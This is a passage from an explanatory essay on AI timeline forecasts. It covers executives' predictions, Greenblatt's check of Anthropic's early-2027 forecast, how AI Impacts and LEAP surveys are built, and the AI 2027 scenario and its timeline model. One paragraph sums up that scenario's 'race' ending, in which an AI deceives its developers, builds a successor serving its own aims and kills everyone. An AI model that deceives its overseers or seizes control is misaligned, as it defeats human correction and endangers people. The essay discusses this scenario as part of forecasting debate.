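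A forecaster who moves the date back a year every year is implying that a year of progress brought the milestone no closer. Such forecasts can be consistent. Someone who sees a 13% chance every year, and who learns nothing from a year in which it doesn't happen, will always give a median five years away, because 0.87⁵ is about one half. But Musk calls AI the fastest-advancing technology he has ever seen, which implies that the yearly chance should rise and the forecast date should get closer. He probably says "five years" to mean "soon" rather than because he calculated it.

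When a forecaster sticks to one date, as Kurzweil has with 2029, the gap between the present and that date shrinks by a year every year, and other people can check the forecast. If the gap shrinks faster, the forecaster has learned, or believes they have learned, something that suggests an earlier arrival. Neither pattern shows that the forecaster is right. Musk's gap shrank most between 2017 and 2024, and the date he ended up with was the one that failed.

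### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic's forecast is more specific than any of Musk's, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined it closely in November 2025. He found that the wording varied. In a blog post about its March 2025 recommendations to the White House science office, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", though it also wrote that they "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took the company to mean that powerful AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027.

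Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Greenblatt turned this description into three abilities that people could check. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research work, virtually all remote work in most companies' scientific research, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. Outsiders may have trouble judging this, because a company could keep its best system private, but he expected strong public evidence soon after any success.

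He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had not said what should happen along the way, so he worked backwards from March 2027 to a path that would fit the forecast.

| Month | Speed-up of engineers in AI companies | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
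| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. His main evidence was the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work inside a company, so AI would still be far from doing all of a company's engineering. Even once it could, he thought another one to four years might pass before powerful AI.

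Greenblatt agreed with the objection that AI would eventually break the trend by speeding up its own development, but he didn't expect this to happen in time. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because research also needs ideas and computing power. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. AI had gone from almost useless for long programming tasks to fairly good at them in 18 months, so it might master them in another 18.

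Anthropic's forecast may also have been less firm than it looked. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, called the forecast a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had got round to withdrawing, and pointed out that Anthropic mentioned it surprisingly rarely for something so important. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed it in September 2025.

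### What 2026 did to both forecasts

AI soon progressed faster than Greenblatt himself had predicted. That spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years.

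He had mainly misjudged tasks that are easy to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on them to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it was around 20 times as long. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its program until they pass, so a bad decision does little damage. In research, where checking an idea may take an expensive experiment, poor judgement still held the models back. His median forecast was early 2031 for when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. His median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is closer to Amodei's powerful AI, was about three and a half years later.

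In early April, according to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by March 2027 required 1.8 times by early April, so progress was slightly behind that forecast. But Greenblatt had expected 1.75 times only by the end of the year, so his forecast was further off than Anthropic's.

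The evidence from November is harder to interpret. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed below, that AI had made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, that would require engineers to work ten times as fast, twice what his path required in September. More likely, AI was helping with much more than engineering, or one of the figures is inaccurate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that simply extending the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for that paper but may not agree with its conclusion.

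Anthropic's forecast still looks more likely to fail than to succeed. AI was supposed to be doing virtually all research engineering in December 2026, but in August it was completing only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, according to Chan and colleagues. However, Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems to do research better than the best humans sometime in 2027. If they are right, Anthropic may miss its date by only months, and the 6% figure looks too low in hindsight.

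### Interests and inside knowledge

Marcus argues that Musk's predictions are so often wrong because they serve his interests, since every error is in the direction that raises the price of his shares. He compares the predictions with a decade of overoptimistic forecasts about driverless cars. Altman has a similar interest. A critic Marcus quotes says OpenAI has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing power through 2030, and it is hard to see how the company could pay for it unless AI becomes much more capable. Marcus also blames reporters, who question politicians' motives but usually print what technology executives say without asking about their last prediction.

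AI executives have a financial interest in being believed, but they may still be right and sincere. People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to start AI companies, so their belief may have come before the financial interest. Some of what they say is also poor advertising. Musk has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and Altman's TIME interview covered the need to slow down frontier research. Cynics reply that calling a product dangerously powerful still promotes it as powerful.

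Executives, however, see results that outsiders cannot. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that company researchers the group respects kept saying automated AI research was coming even sooner than the group thought. The group did not put much weight on this, because many other researchers disagreed, but wrote that "it does count for something". By November Mowshowitz thought that people should have given such statements far more weight. He asked whether they had really needed METR to visit Anthropic before believing what the companies said about their own pace.

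A statement is weaker evidence the more likely the speaker was to make it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has strong private evidence of superhuman AI arriving soon. If its chief executive would say "soon" 95% of the time with that evidence and 80% of the time without it, hearing "soon" should raise the listener's estimate only to 23%. If the executive would say it just 10% of the time without the evidence, the estimate should rise to 70%. Musk has said "soon" since at least 2024, regardless of the year's events, so his statements are close to the first case.

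Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. American investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But the filing is also meant to sell shares, and "may" does not commit the company to a firm prediction.

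Inside knowledge also helps mostly with short-term forecasts. A company can see from an unreleased model what the public will probably have in a few months, but it learns much less about 2030. Insiders have predicted progress too early even over a few months. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged in November that this had not happened, and in May 2026 the share at Anthropic itself was still only over 80%. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. In autumn 2025 AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, but employees thought it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

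Insiders and outsiders also disagree about how much AI already raises productivity. A survey inside Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average productivity gain of four times, while Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two figures may not measure the same thing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what the company meant by productivity and said that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. Anthropic admits that outsiders can't always check its claims. It attributed the sudden improvement in Mythos, its new model that spring, to human research rather than help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", though it gave external reviewers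 more detail.

The executives' reports of what their systems have done recently therefore deserve a good deal of attention, but their predictions of when AI will surpass human intelligence deserve much less. Benjamin Todd's scoring of company leaders, covered later, tests this judgment against a longer record.

### Arthur Mensch and "creating God"

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that his rivals had a "very religious" fascination with AI that surpasses people. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that he was an atheist and so did not believe in AGI.

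This fails as an argument about AI, because whether engineers can build a machine that matches people has nothing to do with whether God exists. It is fairer as a description of how some executives talk. Musk foresees an "age of amazing abundance" in which money will eventually stop mattering, and people who hope for something like that may judge the evidence for it too favorably.

Hogg suggests that Mensch may play down the more worrying forecasts partly because he wants light regulation in Europe. Mensch also has a commercial interest, since Mistral needs customers to believe that its models will not soon be worthless beside an American superintelligence. Still, he expects AI to change work soon. In the same interview he said that workers would have to retrain within about two years, not ten.

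### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect AI's progress. If investors believe it, they pay for more chips and researchers, and the predicted milestone may arrive sooner. Suppose a milestone is eight years away at present levels of spending. A forecast that doubles spending would bring it within four years if progress were proportional to spending. If progress rises only with the square root of spending, because ideas are harder to buy than chips, it would take 5.7 years. A chief executive who had forecast four years would then be wrong by 1.7 years, rather than by the four years expected without the extra spending.

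This takes time, so it is more relevant to Altman's forecast than to Musk's. OpenAI and its partners are building an 800-acre data-centre complex in Texas, which Altman calls a small fraction of what they plan. Such projects can help make Altman's forecast for 2030 come true, but they can do little for Musk's forecast for the end of next year, because there is hardly time to build the data centre by then.

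Ingham, writing for British business owners, treats Musk's five-year forecast as a challenge to every firm still wondering whether AI is worth the trouble, and says that the cost of waiting is rising. Firms that buy AI for this reason fund the next model, whether or not the forecast was sound.

The enthusiasm that Mensch finds religious also funds new companies trying to keep up with the leaders. Mistral raised $113 million a month after its launch, when it had no product and had barely begun to hire. Safety writers worry most about this effect, because a company that expects its rivals to reach superintelligence next year has a reason to cut its own testing short. Musk sees rivals as a safeguard, and told The Economist that they could "keep each other honest" and would need only a week or two to find the problems in a new model. They would have the skill to do it, but each would also gain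 from delaying the others, and none would want to set a standard that its own next model might fail.

A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Investors who expected superintelligence by 2027 may withdraw if it doesn't arrive, and Greenblatt thought that disappointing progress could coincide with serious financial trouble for AI companies. Warnings can lead governments to slow the technology down. Musk told The Economist that he could see no way to stop AI's momentum, and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. The first claim is also a forecast, and it is more likely to come true if the people who could slow AI down believe it.

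## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

Surveys include people who would never publicize a forecast on their own. Most AI researchers also have a much smaller stake in the answer than Musk or Altman do, although many work for companies that sell AI. The dates they give depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### From 170 respondents to 2,778

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (31%). Bostrom used the results in his book *Superintelligence*. The survey asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors put the 50% year at 2050, so people usually quote the result as even odds around 2040 to 2050.

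The sample leaned towards people with a special interest in the question. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy and theory of AI. About two thirds of the people invited from the AGI conferences replied, compared with only a tenth of the members of the Greek AI association.

The AI Impacts project, led by Katja Grace, invited everyone it could contact who had recently published at leading AI venues, covering two venues in 2016 and 2022 and six in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results. The researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines better and cheaper than people at every task, would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

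| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first three surveys are now out of date. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 had not seen ChatGPT, and those in 2023 answered when GPT-4 was about seven months old. The fourth survey dates from 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that forecasts moved earlier but doesn't give a year. Even these respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since its own 2023 survey was much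 larger.

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about the same 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Some of this difference is expected, because a forecast for a task five years away has less room to move than one for a milestone 38 years away. But it also suggests that ChatGPT, the obvious explanation for the HLMI shift, changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their views on particular tasks.

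*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of the 2016 respondents thought Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within 30 years.

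### How three answers become a curve

No respondent draws a full forecast. Grace and her colleagues build one from a few answers:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale.
3. For every future year, they average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves.
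4. They read off the year when the average reaches 50%.

In an invented example, three respondents give answers that fit gamma curves of the same shape. The chance of the milestone within t years is 1 − (1 + t/s)e^(−t/s), where the scale s is 6 years for Ana, 15 for Ben and 60 for Carla.

| Respondent | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
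|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 10, 23 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Ben | 8, 25, 58 | 14% | 50% | 99% |
| Carla | 32, 100, 233 | 1% | 7% | 50% |
| Average | – | 22% | 49% | 83% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years, very close to Ben's median. It reaches 10% after 5.6 years, almost entirely because of Ana's forecast, and 90% after about 147 years, entirely because of Carla's.

The survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 is an average, so a typical researcher may not have given it 10%. The average would be the same if one respondent in eight had said 80% and the rest had said zero. The width of the forecast curve reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents. A larger sample would measure the average researcher's view more precisely, but it wouldn't make the date of HLMI more certain.

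Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. In the example, an analyst could take the middle of the three curves each year instead of the average. That would give Ben's curve, so the median would hardly change, but the 90% date would fall from 147 years to 58. Gamma curves also can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will never surpass people, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%.

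### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

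The wording of the question therefore made more difference than ChatGPT did. AI Impacts had seen the same effect in its earlier surveys and doesn't know which wording gives more accurate answers. The shift since 2022 still looks real, because even the later of the two 2023 figures is earlier than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Asking for probabilities by fixed years causes particular trouble for distant milestones. If the last year offered is 50 years away, a respondent who gives the milestone less than a 50% chance by then never says when it reaches 50%, so that date has to come from the curve fitted to their answers. Suppose that one respondent gives chances of 1%, 4% and 20% within 10, 20 and 50 years, and another gives 4%, 9% and 20%. Gamma curves fitted to these answers put the first respondent's median about 102 years away and the second's about 155, even though the second thinks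 the milestone is more likely in the near future. This alone is reason to put little trust in a median as distant as 2116.

Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of human extinction in the same "1 in X" form. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to enter 5%. That is a reasonable reply about rounding, but it doesn't explain why the lightning example had such an effect.

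### Every task and every occupation

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI. This is strange because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every, or nearly every, occupation. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of researcher. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

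Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents forecast full automation later than HLMI, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered when employers *would* replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible. The full-automation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and picturing real jobs may have made people more cautious.

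That last explanation seems the most plausible, since people can easily agree that a machine will do "every task" without thinking of a particular one. Disruption to science could produce so large a gap only if respondents thought it very likely. When respondents named the last occupations to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. AI has since advanced especially fast in that kind of work.

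The forecasts for individual tasks also seem inconsistent with the forecast for HLMI. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24. People sometimes solve such problems, so a machine that beats them at every task should be able to as well.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 makes no sense. He also stressed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a high bar because it includes physical tasks. The two dates answer nearly equivalent questions, so neither is a safe summary of what researchers believe, though most articles quote only 2047.

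### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys question a new group of people each time, so it is hard to tell whether different results reflect changed opinions or just different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, mostly avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, LEAP surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the American public.

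The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

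The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047.

The headline figure of 2050 leaves out this important condition. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that rough calculation, the experts' forecasts imply even odds of AGI by around 2058. The question is also about when panellists would reach agreement, which might be years after a system had passed both tests.

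LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, three years later than the AI researchers' 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. Yet LEAP's milestone should be much easier to reach than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after the AI researchers, following a period of rapid progress. The later date may be partly because LEAP counts economists and policy researchers as experts, and they may expect slower progress than people who build AI.

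LEAP's questions about the panel's future opinions have caused confusion before. In its first rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each as the best match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expected share of the panel is very different from a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario, and that most will pick a slower one, sees no chance that a majority will pick the rapid one.

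### How far the panel moved in nine months

The institute's comparison over time concerns AI's impact, not the date of AGI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. Levels 7, 8 and 9 are the technology of a decade (such as credit cards), a century (electricity) and a millennium (agriculture), and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

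| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and nearly caught up with them. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest rose from the technology of a decade in 2025 to the technology of a century in 2026. Few participants changed their minds dramatically, with 15% moving up and 11% moving down by more than one level. Experts gave an 11% chance to level 10, the closest level on the scale to people no longer being the most intelligent beings on Earth.

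The groups differed much more about how soon AI would handle long tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. If experts expect this by 2030 but AGI only in 2050, they must think that skill at long programming tasks will carry over slowly to other professions, or that the last few occupations will be very hard to automate.

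When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and all three groups expected it to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The superforecasters' larger revision therefore partly corrects their earlier underestimate. They developed their skill mostly in geopolitics, where governments and borders usually change slowly and forecasts of little change are often right.

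### Who is asked

The choice of people can matter as much as the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the median date by which people who chose to enter its 2025 forecasting survey expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. They used no single definition of AGI, so their answer is not comparable with LEAP's. Such people follow AI closely, but many of them became involved because they already thought AGI would arrive soon.

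The same problem affects comparisons between companies and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's economists and their co-authors, reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of American workers. Some of that difference probably reflects the staff's knowledge and some their enthusiasm, but some arises because the two groups do different work. A programmer at an AI company can expect AI to do most of a programmer's job without believing it could do most of a nurse's.

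Sarma and colleagues note that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, earlier than those from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The market and model estimates are more recent and often use a definition of AGI that is easier to meet, so the gap does not show that researchers are unusually cautious.

### Concern in the mainstream

AI safety writers also often cite the AI Impacts surveys to show how many researchers think AI could be catastrophic. In 2023, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

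Grace argues that such guesses are informative even if they are poor forecasts. The surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about it. People used to say that none were, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

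Critics doubt that survey respondents are typical of AI researchers. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, lilly objected that only 15% of those invited had responded. Researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts had tried to prevent this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of 5%.

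These checks make a large bias unlikely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think. At least half of the 2,778 respondents, or about 1,400 people, gave a risk of 5% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond sees no risk, those 1,400 would be 7% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited. That is more than enough to refute the claim that no AI researcher is worried, but safety writers can call the worry mainstream only if the respondents are fairly typical.

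A representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier median date for HLMI, judging by the known differences in who replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### What researchers know about dates

A more basic objection is that publishing papers about AI does not teach researchers to forecast its progress. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and may know little about the money, politics and hardware that also affect the pace. Answers to the same question vary so widely that most must be far off, whatever happens. The average could still be accurate if the errors cancelled out, but the sudden shift in 2023 suggests that many researchers had been making the same error before then.

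Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. Any decision to regulate AI, or to leave it alone for ten years, already depends on an assumption about how fast it will progress, and the view of thousands of informed people is often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a fair case for consulting researchers, but not for planning around 2047. Grace doesn't argue for that either, and recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and a prompt for more careful work.

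Some safety readers think the surveys collect forecasts of the wrong event. HLMI requires machines to do everything, including installing the wiring in a new house, which respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do in 17 years. An AI with the abilities named in Ngo's version of the second-species argument could take power from people without being able to wire a house. Even an accurate date for HLMI would therefore not show how much time there was to prepare.

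## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Surveys record when people expect powerful AI but give little detail about how it would come about. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, along with the calculations behind their dates. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks of its launch in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

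Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI 2027 project. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, worked on the timeline model with Nikola Jurkovic. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean were co-authors, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing, though he also got many things wrong.

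### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next.

1. During 2026 OpenBrain's AI takes over much of the routine coding, which speeds up AI research.
2. In March 2027 the company has a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.
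3. By the autumn AI is also better than the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
4. By the end of the year these AI researchers have produced a superintelligence.

AI 2027 puts dates on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Parts of the scenario were tried out in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and more than 100 people commented on drafts.

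The story splits in two when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest AI is deceiving them. In the "race" ending they keep using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI designs a successor that serves its own aims, and superintelligent AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company shuts the AI down and builds new ones whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

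The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same starting point. The two endings are therefore not a forecast of even odds, and the authors gave no probability for either.

### Why the title says 2027

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the group began writing in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have taken a lot of work.

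A mode can easily come years before a median, as the invented forecast in the first section showed. But a title with a year in it suggests a prediction for that year, and one of the authors had argued for calling the scenario "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead. The group did not add a note about modes and medians to the website until November 2025, seven months after publication.

### Counting the doublings

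The simpler of the two timeline models extends METR's time horizons into the future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, and the forecasters used 80%. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about three hours. Suppose full automation of coding requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one working year.

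1. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 ÷ 3, or 667.
2. That takes log₂ 667, or about 9.4, doublings.
3. At four months per doubling, 9.4 doublings take 37.5 months, which gives a date in mid-2029.
4. At 5.5 months per doubling, they take almost 52 months, which gives about August 2030.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | August 2030 |
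| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 11.0 | December 2029 | April 2031 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only about six months at the faster rate, while switching to the slower rate adds 14 months even for the easier target. An error in the required horizon therefore has a fairly small effect unless it is very large. The error could have been that large in 2025, because Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it needed ten years. Their estimates differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take about two years at four months each.

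### When each doubling takes less time

The forecasters also gave a 45% chance to a faster kind of growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. For T = 4, r = 0.9 and n = 9.4, this gives 25 months, so the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in May 2028 instead of mid-2029.

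The total time is at most T/(1 − r), or 40 months here, however many doublings there are, so the horizon would be infinite by August 2029. The steady trend takes almost 40 months to reach 2,000 hours.

Lifland gives two reasons to expect such a curve. The first is that METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The second is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes new specialist knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes more of the same planning and error-correction.

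The first argument shows only that the trend must bend eventually. An early forecast requires the trend to bend before AI can automate coding, and Lifland relies on intuition to argue that it will. He expects, from his own experience of programming, that the effect will become substantial at tasks that take weeks to months.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected most to the accelerating curve. Under the forecasters' settings, the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would reach it within those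 45 months.

The AI Futures Project answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is. An AI with a nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. This answers the nanosecond example, but the accelerating forecast still depends mainly on today's doubling time and on the 10% figure, which nobody had measured.

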